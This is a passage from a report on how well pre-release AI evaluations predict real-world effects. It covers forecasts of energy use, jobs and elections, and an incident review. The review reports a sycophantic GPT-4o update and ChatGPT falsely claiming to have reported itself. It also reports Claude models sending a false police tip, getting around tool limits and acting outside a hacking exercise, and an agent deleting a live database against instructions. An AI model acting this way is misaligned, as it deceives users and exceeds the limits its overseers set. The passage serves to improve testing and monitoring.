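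The AMIE results look very different from those of Bean and colleagues, whose participants identified fewer relevant conditions with a chatbot than the control group did without one. Those participants played patients from a written scenario and had to decide what to tell a general chatbot. AMIE's patients had real symptoms, and AMIE was built to ask about them. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from role-play, so neither result reliably predicts how the public would fare with an unsupervised medical chatbot.

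### A review of 28 failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which a system did well on a benchmark or internal measure but disappointed in practice. Nine concern education, six software, nine healthcare and four law. In one case, a study found security weaknesses in about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant Copilot completed. Tests that check only whether code runs would miss these weaknesses. In another case, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

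The review does not explain how the authors found or selected the cases, all of which are failures. It can show several ways a good score misleads, but not how often this happens, because it does not count the systems whose scores proved accurate. The authors nevertheless call the gap "systematic".

Many of the cases also provide little evidence about generative AI after release. The sepsis tool, a criminal sentencing score and an algorithm that allocated healthcare by predicted cost all produce predictions instead of text. The case on AI-written summaries rests on memory research from 2006 and 2011, and its claim is only that such summaries plausibly weaken learning. The paper is also careless in places. It gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different passages, and its table describes the sepsis tool's outside test as showing "high or reasonable" performance.

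Most of the cases compare benchmark results with actual use. Very few compare the results of a controlled study of people with what happens in ordinary use, and the mental health chatbot cases come closest. The review therefore supports testing with people before release, but provides little evidence about how well such tests predict what happens afterward.

### Ways to improve prediction

Longer trials would detect harm that develops slowly and show which early effects fade. They would also lose more participants, and the company might replace the model several times before the trials ended. Extra months help detect rare harm only if new cases keep appearing.

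Recruiting people who already use a chatbot heavily would help more with rare harm, because a higher starting rate makes a change easier to detect. If 1% of recruits would show serious signs anyway, detecting a doubling would take about 2,300 people per group instead of 33,600. But the study would miss anyone who had a bad experience and left, and researchers could not observe how the remaining users' attachment began. Vulnerable participants would also need protection. Live supervision by a doctor was feasible for AMIE's 100 patients but would be very expensive for thousands of people talking to a chatbot at night.

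A company could also release a new model gradually and choose at random who receives it first. This keeps the benefits of random assignment while people use the product for their own purposes. Two groups of 33,600 would be fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The comparison would show whether the new model is worse than the old one, but would not detect harm common to both. The company would also need data on outcomes that chat records do not contain, such as sleep, contact with friends or admission to hospital. Phang and colleagues believe that users should be told about experiments on emotional wellbeing and choose to join them. Requiring consent would bring back some of the self-selection that a random release is meant to avoid.

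Registering predictions before launch lets others see how well a study predicted, though it does not make the study more realistic. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that developers file a plan before deployment that names the setting, outcomes, comparison groups, timeline and subgroups. The GPT-5.4 forecasts show why the date matters. Williams and colleagues registered them on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April, after release but before they looked at the results. They later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. With the forecasts filed before release, the simulation did not significantly outperform the older tests (p = 0.13). It did in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

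## Estimating effects on society before release

OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance proved wrong within weeks, although it covered only what one model would write. To estimate effects on society, a forecaster must also predict how many people will use a system and how employers, voters and competitors will respond. This difficulty is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used. Weidinger and colleagues expected forecasting to give some early insight, and enough time has passed to check several forecasts.

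### Energy and water

Resource use is the easiest effect to estimate early, because a developer can measure the electricity a model uses before anyone else has access to it. Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide, according to Laurent (2026), in *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?* The total depends on demand:

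total energy = energy per prompt × number of prompts.

Each day, a billion such prompts would use 240 megawatt-hours of electricity (a constant draw of 10 megawatts) and 260,000 litres of water, and would emit 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

This calculation treats the median as if it were the mean, but a few prompts, such as requests to analyse a long document, may use far more energy than the median. The table shows how the daily total changes with the assumptions. The 10 Wh figure for a heavy prompt is hypothetical.

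| Assumption | Electricity per day |
|---|---|
| 1 billion prompts at 0.24 Wh | 240 MWh |
| 1 billion prompts at 0.34 Wh | 340 MWh |
| 1 billion prompts, 95% at 0.24 Wh and 5% at 10 Wh | 728 MWh |
| 5 billion prompts at 0.24 Wh | 1,200 MWh |

The 0.34 Wh figure for an average ChatGPT query comes from Sam Altman. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, compares it with Google's figure and an estimate of about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o by the research organisation Epoch AI. The three figures are fairly close for an ordinary chat, so most of the uncertainty about total energy use comes from the number of prompts and the share of heavy ones.

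Forecasts of energy use need to account for demand as well as efficiency. Google reported that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, but its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The periods overlap only partly, and the data centres also run search, video and cloud services. Still, a forecaster who looked only at efficiency would have expected consumption to fall.

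The result also depends on what the estimate includes. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that Google's water figure leaves out the water power plants use to generate the electricity, and that researchers put the full amount far higher. Carbon estimates also vary. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses a default of 640 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, for electricity from gas generators. At that rate, 0.24 Wh would cause about 0.15 grams of emissions, five times Google's figure.

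The dashboard also shows how outsiders can estimate the energy use of a model they cannot measure. The group measures open models on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and infers its energy use from theirs. It gives separate estimates for chats and for agentic sessions, in which a model works through a long task. A 2025 figure for a chat prompt is a poor guide to the energy use of a coding agent that runs for hours.

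### Jobs

In 2023, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs*, a well-known early estimate of generative AI's effects on work. They had people and GPT-4 read descriptions of the tasks in each US occupation and judge whether each task was "exposed", meaning that a language model, alone or with software built on it, could at least halve the time the task took without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that about 19% had at least half exposed.

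The study did not predict how many jobs would disappear, or when. Exposure, like any measure of overlap between a model's abilities and a job's tasks, suggests where to look for an effect, but not its size or direction.

By late 2026, the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, rather than the 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The comparison comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

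RAISE US has a stake in the subject. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, it has more than $500 million to spend on programmes such as training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. But besides AI, the report points to higher interest rates and to companies shrinking again after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

The gap between expected and actual white-collar employment depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected number of jobs in 2026 would be about 1.1 million lower, and most of the gap would disappear. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes an earlier calculation, based on hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019 and a different set of office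 sectors, that put the number of missing jobs at 2.3 million.

The timing also makes AI unlikely to explain the start of the decline, which began only months after ChatGPT appeared, when few businesses were using generative AI. *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (Axios, 2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York think remote work has contributed to young graduates' difficulties, although they expect AI to matter more in future. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services, two fields thought vulnerable to AI, led a rise in job openings in October 2026. The hiring rate held steady that month, so the openings had not yet produced more jobs.

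Comparing occupations can rule out causes that affect them all equally. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford study, found that employment of early-career workers in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% to 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. *The First Rung Problem* (2026), which summarises the study, also notes that Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear correlation. The Stanford result is consistent with AI replacing routine junior work, but also with any other cause that affects junior office staff most, such as a hiring freeze.

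*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used records of how people used Claude instead of theoretical exposure. It compared 321 occupations before and after 2023 and found no detectable effect on employment. However, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, and the lowest earners accounted for most of the fall. This fits poorly with the account of missing white-collar jobs and with the 2023 study, which found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. The method also can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that began to affect the same occupations after 2023.

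Comparing AI with an earlier technology also leaves its future effects uncertain. In *Frozen job ladder*, economists at the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) note that the spread of computers and the internet brought productivity growth above 3% a year, compared with 0.8% in the latest figures they cite. They consider it too early to declare a structural break. The gains from computers took time to appear. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Low productivity growth now is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do over a decade.

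### Forecasts of adoption

Forecasts of how much people would use AI are easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd had joined expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July.

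Not every forecast was too low. Todd had predicted that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and thinks this may prove too high. Forecasts of what models could do were sometimes close. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters were 20 points too low.

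A detailed scenario can also overestimate some developments and underestimate others. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might develop. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. But the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

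According to Todd, most forecasters underestimated AI adoption but correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. This is compatible with the Burning Glass figures, since 1.5 million jobs is about 1% of US employment and AI may explain only part of the gap. Adoption and its effects need separate forecasts, because forecasters can be wrong about one and right about the other.

### The 2024 elections

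Many experts expected generative AI to damage public knowledge during the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, citing AI and the coming elections. But Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that a larger supply of false stories would make little difference, because such stories were already plentiful and few people sought them out.

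Later studies mostly support the second forecast. Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

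These counts include only what somebody noticed, so they could miss a convincing fake or a covert campaign of AI-written comments. They also do not show how anyone voted. The evidence is strong enough to reject the prediction that a visible flood of deepfakes would decide elections, but not to rule out small effects.

The failed prediction of harm was based only on AI's capabilities. Harm also depends on how many voters AI reaches and persuades, and both numbers can change. In an experiment before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Few voters had such conversations in 2024, so the absence of the predicted harm that year is poor evidence of what would happen in an election in which many people ask a chatbot about the candidates.

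### Uniformity

Researchers can study some effects of scale by treating a set of experimental results as a small society. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Other participants rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI.

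Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure that included whether a publisher might want the story. The less creative writers gained most. Doshi and Hauser also compared numerical representations of the stories' meanings and found that stories by writers with AI ideas were more alike than stories by people working alone. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though its use made the stories less varied as a group.

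Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch later found the same pattern in brainstorming tasks. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), they reanalysed five experiments by another team and found that ChatGPT users' ideas were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. When people had to invent a toy from a fan and a brick, nine of those using ChatGPT independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The study was not an exact replication of the story experiment.

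Ashkinaze and colleagues found a different result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, and their ideas became examples for later participants. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the ideas of the whole group became more diverse but no more creative. The AI examples may have added variety because they were mixed with human ones, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked one model for help with the same assignment. A developer can test for uniformity before release, but the result may depend on how people end up using the model.

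No experiment of this kind shows that published fiction has become more uniform. Editors may reject familiar stories and readers may tire of them, which would push writers back towards variety.

### Staged release and experiments on whole groups

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to some people or organisations first and observes the effects before going further. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest that November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during this period. The staged release provided useful evidence about GPT-2 but little warning of the effects of ChatGPT, which gave the public access to a much better model three years later.

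Researchers can measure effects more precisely when one firm introduces a tool gradually. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and novices gained most. However, an employer whose novices work faster may also hire fewer of them. In the Stanford study, early-career employment fell in exposed occupations, which included customer service. The firm's records could show the productivity gain but not what happened across the labour market.

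Randomly choosing which *individuals* receive a system does not solve this problem. Someone without access still competes for jobs with people who have it and reads the same news. Researchers can reduce such spillovers by assigning whole schools, firms or towns, but they then need many more people, because members of a group resemble one another. If each group has m members and ρ is the correlation between members' outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of

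1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 schools of 200 pupils and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 11, so the 20,000 pupils would provide roughly as much information as 1,800 pupils assigned individually. For effects on a national election or labour market, there may be no separate groups to compare.

### Many models in one society

Even a well-measured effect of AI may be impossible to trace to one model. Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for three new models in September 2026 alone. If hiring changed that autumn, employment statistics could not show which of these or earlier models were responsible. Many people also use several chatbots, and companies build models from different developers into the same software.

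A model can also be responsible for an effect in more than one sense. Suppose that a chatbot answers 300 million prompts a day and that, without it, users would take 90% of those prompts to equally efficient rivals. The chatbot uses the electricity for 300 million prompts but adds only 30 million prompts' worth to the total. If every developer reported only what its own release added, each could truthfully report a small effect even though the industry had a large one.

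Competing models can jointly cause the same effect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, many compared it to a river. If models are this alike, a society that uses ten of them may become almost as uniform as one that uses a single model, and withdrawing any one of the ten would change little.

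An effect is easier to attribute to one product when there are records specific to that product. A company can measure the electricity its own model uses, and an abrupt update can show how a product's users react, as the changes to Replika and ChatGPT did. Such records seldom exist for effects on employment and public opinion, so it makes more sense to estimate the combined effect of all similar models and then how much a new one would add.

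### What a useful estimate contains

A rough estimate can improve on an unstated guess. Developers and governments make plans that depend on future effects even when nobody has written down an estimate, and only a written estimate can be scored for accuracy later.

A range is more honest than a single figure if its assumptions are stated. The consultancy McKinsey expects about 11 million US workers in declining occupations to need new kinds of jobs over the next decade. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026) gives a range of 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that changes their demand for workers. Readers who expect rapid adoption can look to the upper end, and later data on adoption can narrow the range.

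Simulations need the same treatment. They calculate what follows if AI affects the economy through an assumed mechanism. The research arm of the job site Indeed considered three mechanisms: AI makes workers more productive in their existing jobs, replaces some tasks and with them some jobs, or creates new tasks for people. If replacement dominates, unemployment in the US information sector could reach 21.2% by 2032, according to HR Dive. Researchers can't check that figure for years, but they can check sooner which mechanism is at work. Headlines often omit the assumption behind a projection. Anthropic drew up scenarios for three levels of disruption to US jobs, but *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gave only one outcome in its headline.

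A forecast made before release is conditional, because it concerns what will happen *if* a company releases a model. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes doing as well on conditional questions as an open challenge. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because once the company releases the model, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

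In the meantime, evaluators can score forecasts of early indicators. Energy use per task and the similarity of a model's answers can be measured before release. After release, the share of job postings open to beginners may change before total employment does. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, this share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the wider economy. A forecaster who attributes this gap to AI could predict that it will widen as adoption grows, and state in advance what would count against that explanation, such as a recovery in beginners' postings while AI use keeps rising.

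## Which evaluations could have caught known incidents

Forecasters work forward from a system to its effects. Evaluators can also work backward, from harm that has already happened to a test that might have revealed it. For each incident they can ask four questions:

1. Could any test available at the time have shown the problem?
2. Which layer offered the cheapest test that would have shown it?
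3. Did the developer run that test?
4. Would anyone have acted on the result?

The second question matters because people often cite incidents as a reason to test with users, and an incident supports that argument only if a cheaper test of the model alone would have missed the problem. The last two questions separate cases where the developer never ran a suitable test from cases where it had a warning and carried on. More testing helps only in the first kind of case. Whether anyone would have acted is the hardest question to answer, and the best evidence is usually how the developer treated similar findings at the time.

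After an incident, the right test looks obvious, but beforehand it was one of thousands that a developer might have run. 404 Media quotes Luke Nicholls, co-author of a study of chatbots and delusions, who has some sympathy for AI companies because they probably did not anticipate such harm. One check against hindsight is whether somebody named the risk in a document written before the incident. Another is how often the same test would have raised an alarm about a harmless release, since a test that flags every release cannot identify the dangerous ones.

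### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had changed several parts of the training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

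Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

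A capability test would probably have been enough to catch OpenAI's sycophantic update. Testers could have written prompts in which the user is mistaken or about to do something rash, and counted how often the model agreed. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Within days of withdrawing the update, the company was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The main obstacle therefore doesn't seem to have been a failure to foresee the risk or a lack of ways to test for it.

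The A/B test was the only evidence from the human interaction layer, and it was misleading because it measured whether people liked the replies rather than how the replies affected them. Sharma and colleagues later found the same problem in users' ratings of Claude.

A poor sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its results on hallucination and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. OpenAI has since changed this policy. The testers' doubts are also weaker evidence than they now appear. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it does not say in its account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble.

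Ordinary use exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, knew by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

### Emotional reliance on GPT-4o

In this case the developer named the risk well in advance. OpenAI's August 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* reports that some early testers wrote to the model as if they were forming a bond with it. One wrote, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these messages benign but said the effects needed study over longer periods and among more varied users.

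The company followed this up with its MIT trial and its analysis of ChatGPT conversations. But in May 2025, nine months after the system card, OpenAI wrote that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. It introduced tests for emotional reliance that October. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* describes a lawsuit filed in the meantime by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which claims that ChatGPT validated their son's thoughts of self-harm, leading to his suicide. This is an allegation, and it concerns replies about self-harm as well as attachment, so we cannot conclude from it that a test for emotional reliance would have saved him.

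A capability test is enough to detect whether a model encourages dependence, but detecting dependence itself takes a longer study. Even a timely study might have changed little, because the MIT trial found no significant effect of any assigned condition, which would have given OpenAI little reason to delay. OpenAI's failure was closer to a failure to act than a failure to measure, because it noticed the risk and studied it but did not connect the results to a decision about release.

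### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new form of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT had encouraged him for nearly a month. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and described his findings in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

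Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler ran classifiers from OpenAI's research with MIT on Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, it is unclear whether OpenAI was applying such classifiers to users' conversations at the time.

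These percentages come from a conversation that Adler already knew had gone badly, so they don't measure how often the classifiers flag harmless conversations, such as an enthusiastic discussion of somebody's novel. If a rule wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it would produce 80,000 false alarms each week. OpenAI could not have had people read all of those conversations carefully, but it could have responded automatically, for example by switching to a more cautious model.

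Running the classifiers on real conversations is a form of monitoring, so it belongs to the human interaction layer. It could have shortened Brooks's ordeal but not stopped it from starting. A simulated conversation before release might have revealed the same behaviour with less effort, but only if the simulated user did not correct the delusion, which Huang's main simulator often did.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it replied that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. A tester could have caught the false claim before release by asking the chatbot to report a conversation and checking its answer against a list of the product's features.

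Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected, it sent general advice about chatbot errors, and a third exchange was no more helpful. Whatever OpenAI's classifiers were doing, the company received a detailed warning from the person affected and did not act on it.

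### Grok's images of real people

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people. A capability test would probably have caught this. Testers could have supplied photographs of consenting adults, asked for sexualised versions in many wordings, and counted how often Grok complied. They would not have needed an experiment with users, because such images are among the outputs that Solaiman and colleagues consider unacceptable in any setting.

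A test of this kind would not have predicted how many images people would make or how widely the images would spread, but xAI did not need to know either to see a reason to block the requests.

The last two questions require evidence from inside the company. The public would have seen the same images whether xAI failed to measure the risk because its testers never tried such requests, or failed to act on the test results and released the feature anyway.

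### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents from the company's own tests and internal work. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

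In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

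Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic the following week. The police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

Hardly anyone would have thought to test for a false witness statement in a murder case. But Anthropic could have run the same tasks on copies of websites, where submitted forms would not reach anyone, or set its monitoring to flag every form Claude sent to an outside site. Both are capability tests, because no user is involved. The main failure was in measurement, because Anthropic had the evidence for ten weeks before it looked, and it acted once it did. It notified the agencies concerned and suspended live internet access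 for its internal evaluations.

A government evaluator made a similar mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

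Behaviour this common is easy to find. If each run independently has a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs is

1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Ten trial runs in a sealed copy of the internet would probably have revealed the problem. A model might behave differently if it detected that the copy was artificial, but the test would have cost little and put no outsiders at risk. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

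### The cases compared

| Incident | Cheapest test likely to have shown it | Layer | Run in time? | Would anyone have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Prompts that invite false agreement | Capability | No | Doubtful, since behaviour problems seldom blocked releases |
| Emotional reliance | Scoring replies that encourage dependence; a long study to detect dependence itself | Capability; human interaction | Studied, but outside the release process | Doubtful, since no result was tied to a release |
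| Allan Brooks | Classifiers on long conversations | Human interaction | Unclear | Doubtful, given the response to his complaints |
| Grok's images | Requests to sexualise photographs of consenting adults | Capability | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude on websites | The same tasks on copied sites | Capability | No; log review came ten weeks later | Yes, judging by the response once staff found the tip |
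| Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | The same exercise in a sealed environment | Capability | No | Probably, since AISI later changed its practice |

In four of the six cases, a test of the model alone would probably have been enough, so these incidents give little support to the claim that developers need studies of users to catch most serious problems. They are better evidence that developers need information from users to decide what to test. A sycophancy test takes little effort to run, but OpenAI added one to its release process only after the public had used the update.

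More measurement would not have solved every case. OpenAI already had its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, its own published warning about emotional reliance, and Brooks's emails, but each needed someone with the authority and willingness to respond.

The six cases cannot show how often each layer would catch an incident, because they were chosen for being prominent or well documented, and a different selection could give a different count. Existing databases do not give this rate either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares the main information recorded by five incident collections, including its own. Between them, the collections record harms, causes, sectors and technical mechanisms, but none lists the layer of evaluation that could have caught the incident. To estimate the rate, someone would have to apply the four questions to each record.

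### Failures without an attacker

The Agent Incident Registry is still useful for finding gaps in tests. It contains 487 public reports, from 2022 to September 2026, of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action. The table divides those 336 by how the problem came to light. Its totals combine counts that Kumar and colleagues give separately for systems with different degrees of autonomy.

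| How the problem came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Weakness reported to or by the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

Of the 81 records with actual harm, 34 (42%) involved no attacker. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database even though people had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

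Many security tests cannot detect such failures. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that each hide an attacker's instruction in material the agent retrieves. An agent could resist every attack and still delete a database unprompted. To test for that, evaluators would have to vary the system's workload, permissions and state with no attacker present. OpenAI's release tests had a similar gap in April 2025, since a sycophantic model can do harm even when no user is malicious.

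The full registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, but 44 of these involve non-generative systems, mainly autonomous machines operating in the physical world. The smaller figure of 38 is more relevant to chatbots and software agents.

### Incident reports as evidence

An incident report can show that a failure is possible and suggest a test for it, but not how often the failure occurs, because nobody counts the uses in which nothing went wrong. Overall, 24% of the records in the table involve actual harm, but that share mostly reflects who publishes reports. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them involving actual harm. Without that site the share would be 31%, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%.

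Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to rank vendors or estimate risk. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. The registry excludes deepfakes, so Grok's images would probably not appear in it.

Incident databases can also penalise openness, because a company that never searches its logs can end up with a cleaner record. The false police tip became public because Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found. The police had not noticed it, and no news outlet could have reported it.

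Even a thorough search of transcripts can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a review of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The review found three cases but overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Few outsiders could run such a search because they do not have the logs.

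Databases also differ in what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that some definitions require actual harm and others include events that nearly caused it. The false tip would fit a definition that includes near misses, but might not fit one that requires harm. It is also unclear whether a bad update that reaches millions of people is one incident or many. Aviation and other high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses because they can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of that kind for AI.

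Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered operational incidents of all kinds, so the share could be quite different for psychological harm. Diffuse harm is even harder to detect. None of the six cases above is systemic, perhaps because a gradual fall in hiring or trust has no date and no obvious person to report it.

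### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

Incident records help developers test for failures that somebody has already noticed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen.

The classic answer, the Good-Turing estimate, comes from problems such as counting animal species:

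chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations.

If 20 kinds of failure each occur once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 2%. This is because testers who have seen many kinds only once have probably missed others that are about as rare.

A developer who recalculates this after every session may stop during a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper limit that is valid no matter when testing stops. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of error α, such as 5%. Testing ends when the limit falls below ε, and the true chance of a new kind of failure is then below ε with probability at least 1 − α.

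The researchers tried this on records of real coding sessions, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. With a tolerance of 10%, testing took an average of 3,045 sessions. When a language model did part of the grading, only 896 sessions needed a fully reliable label, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

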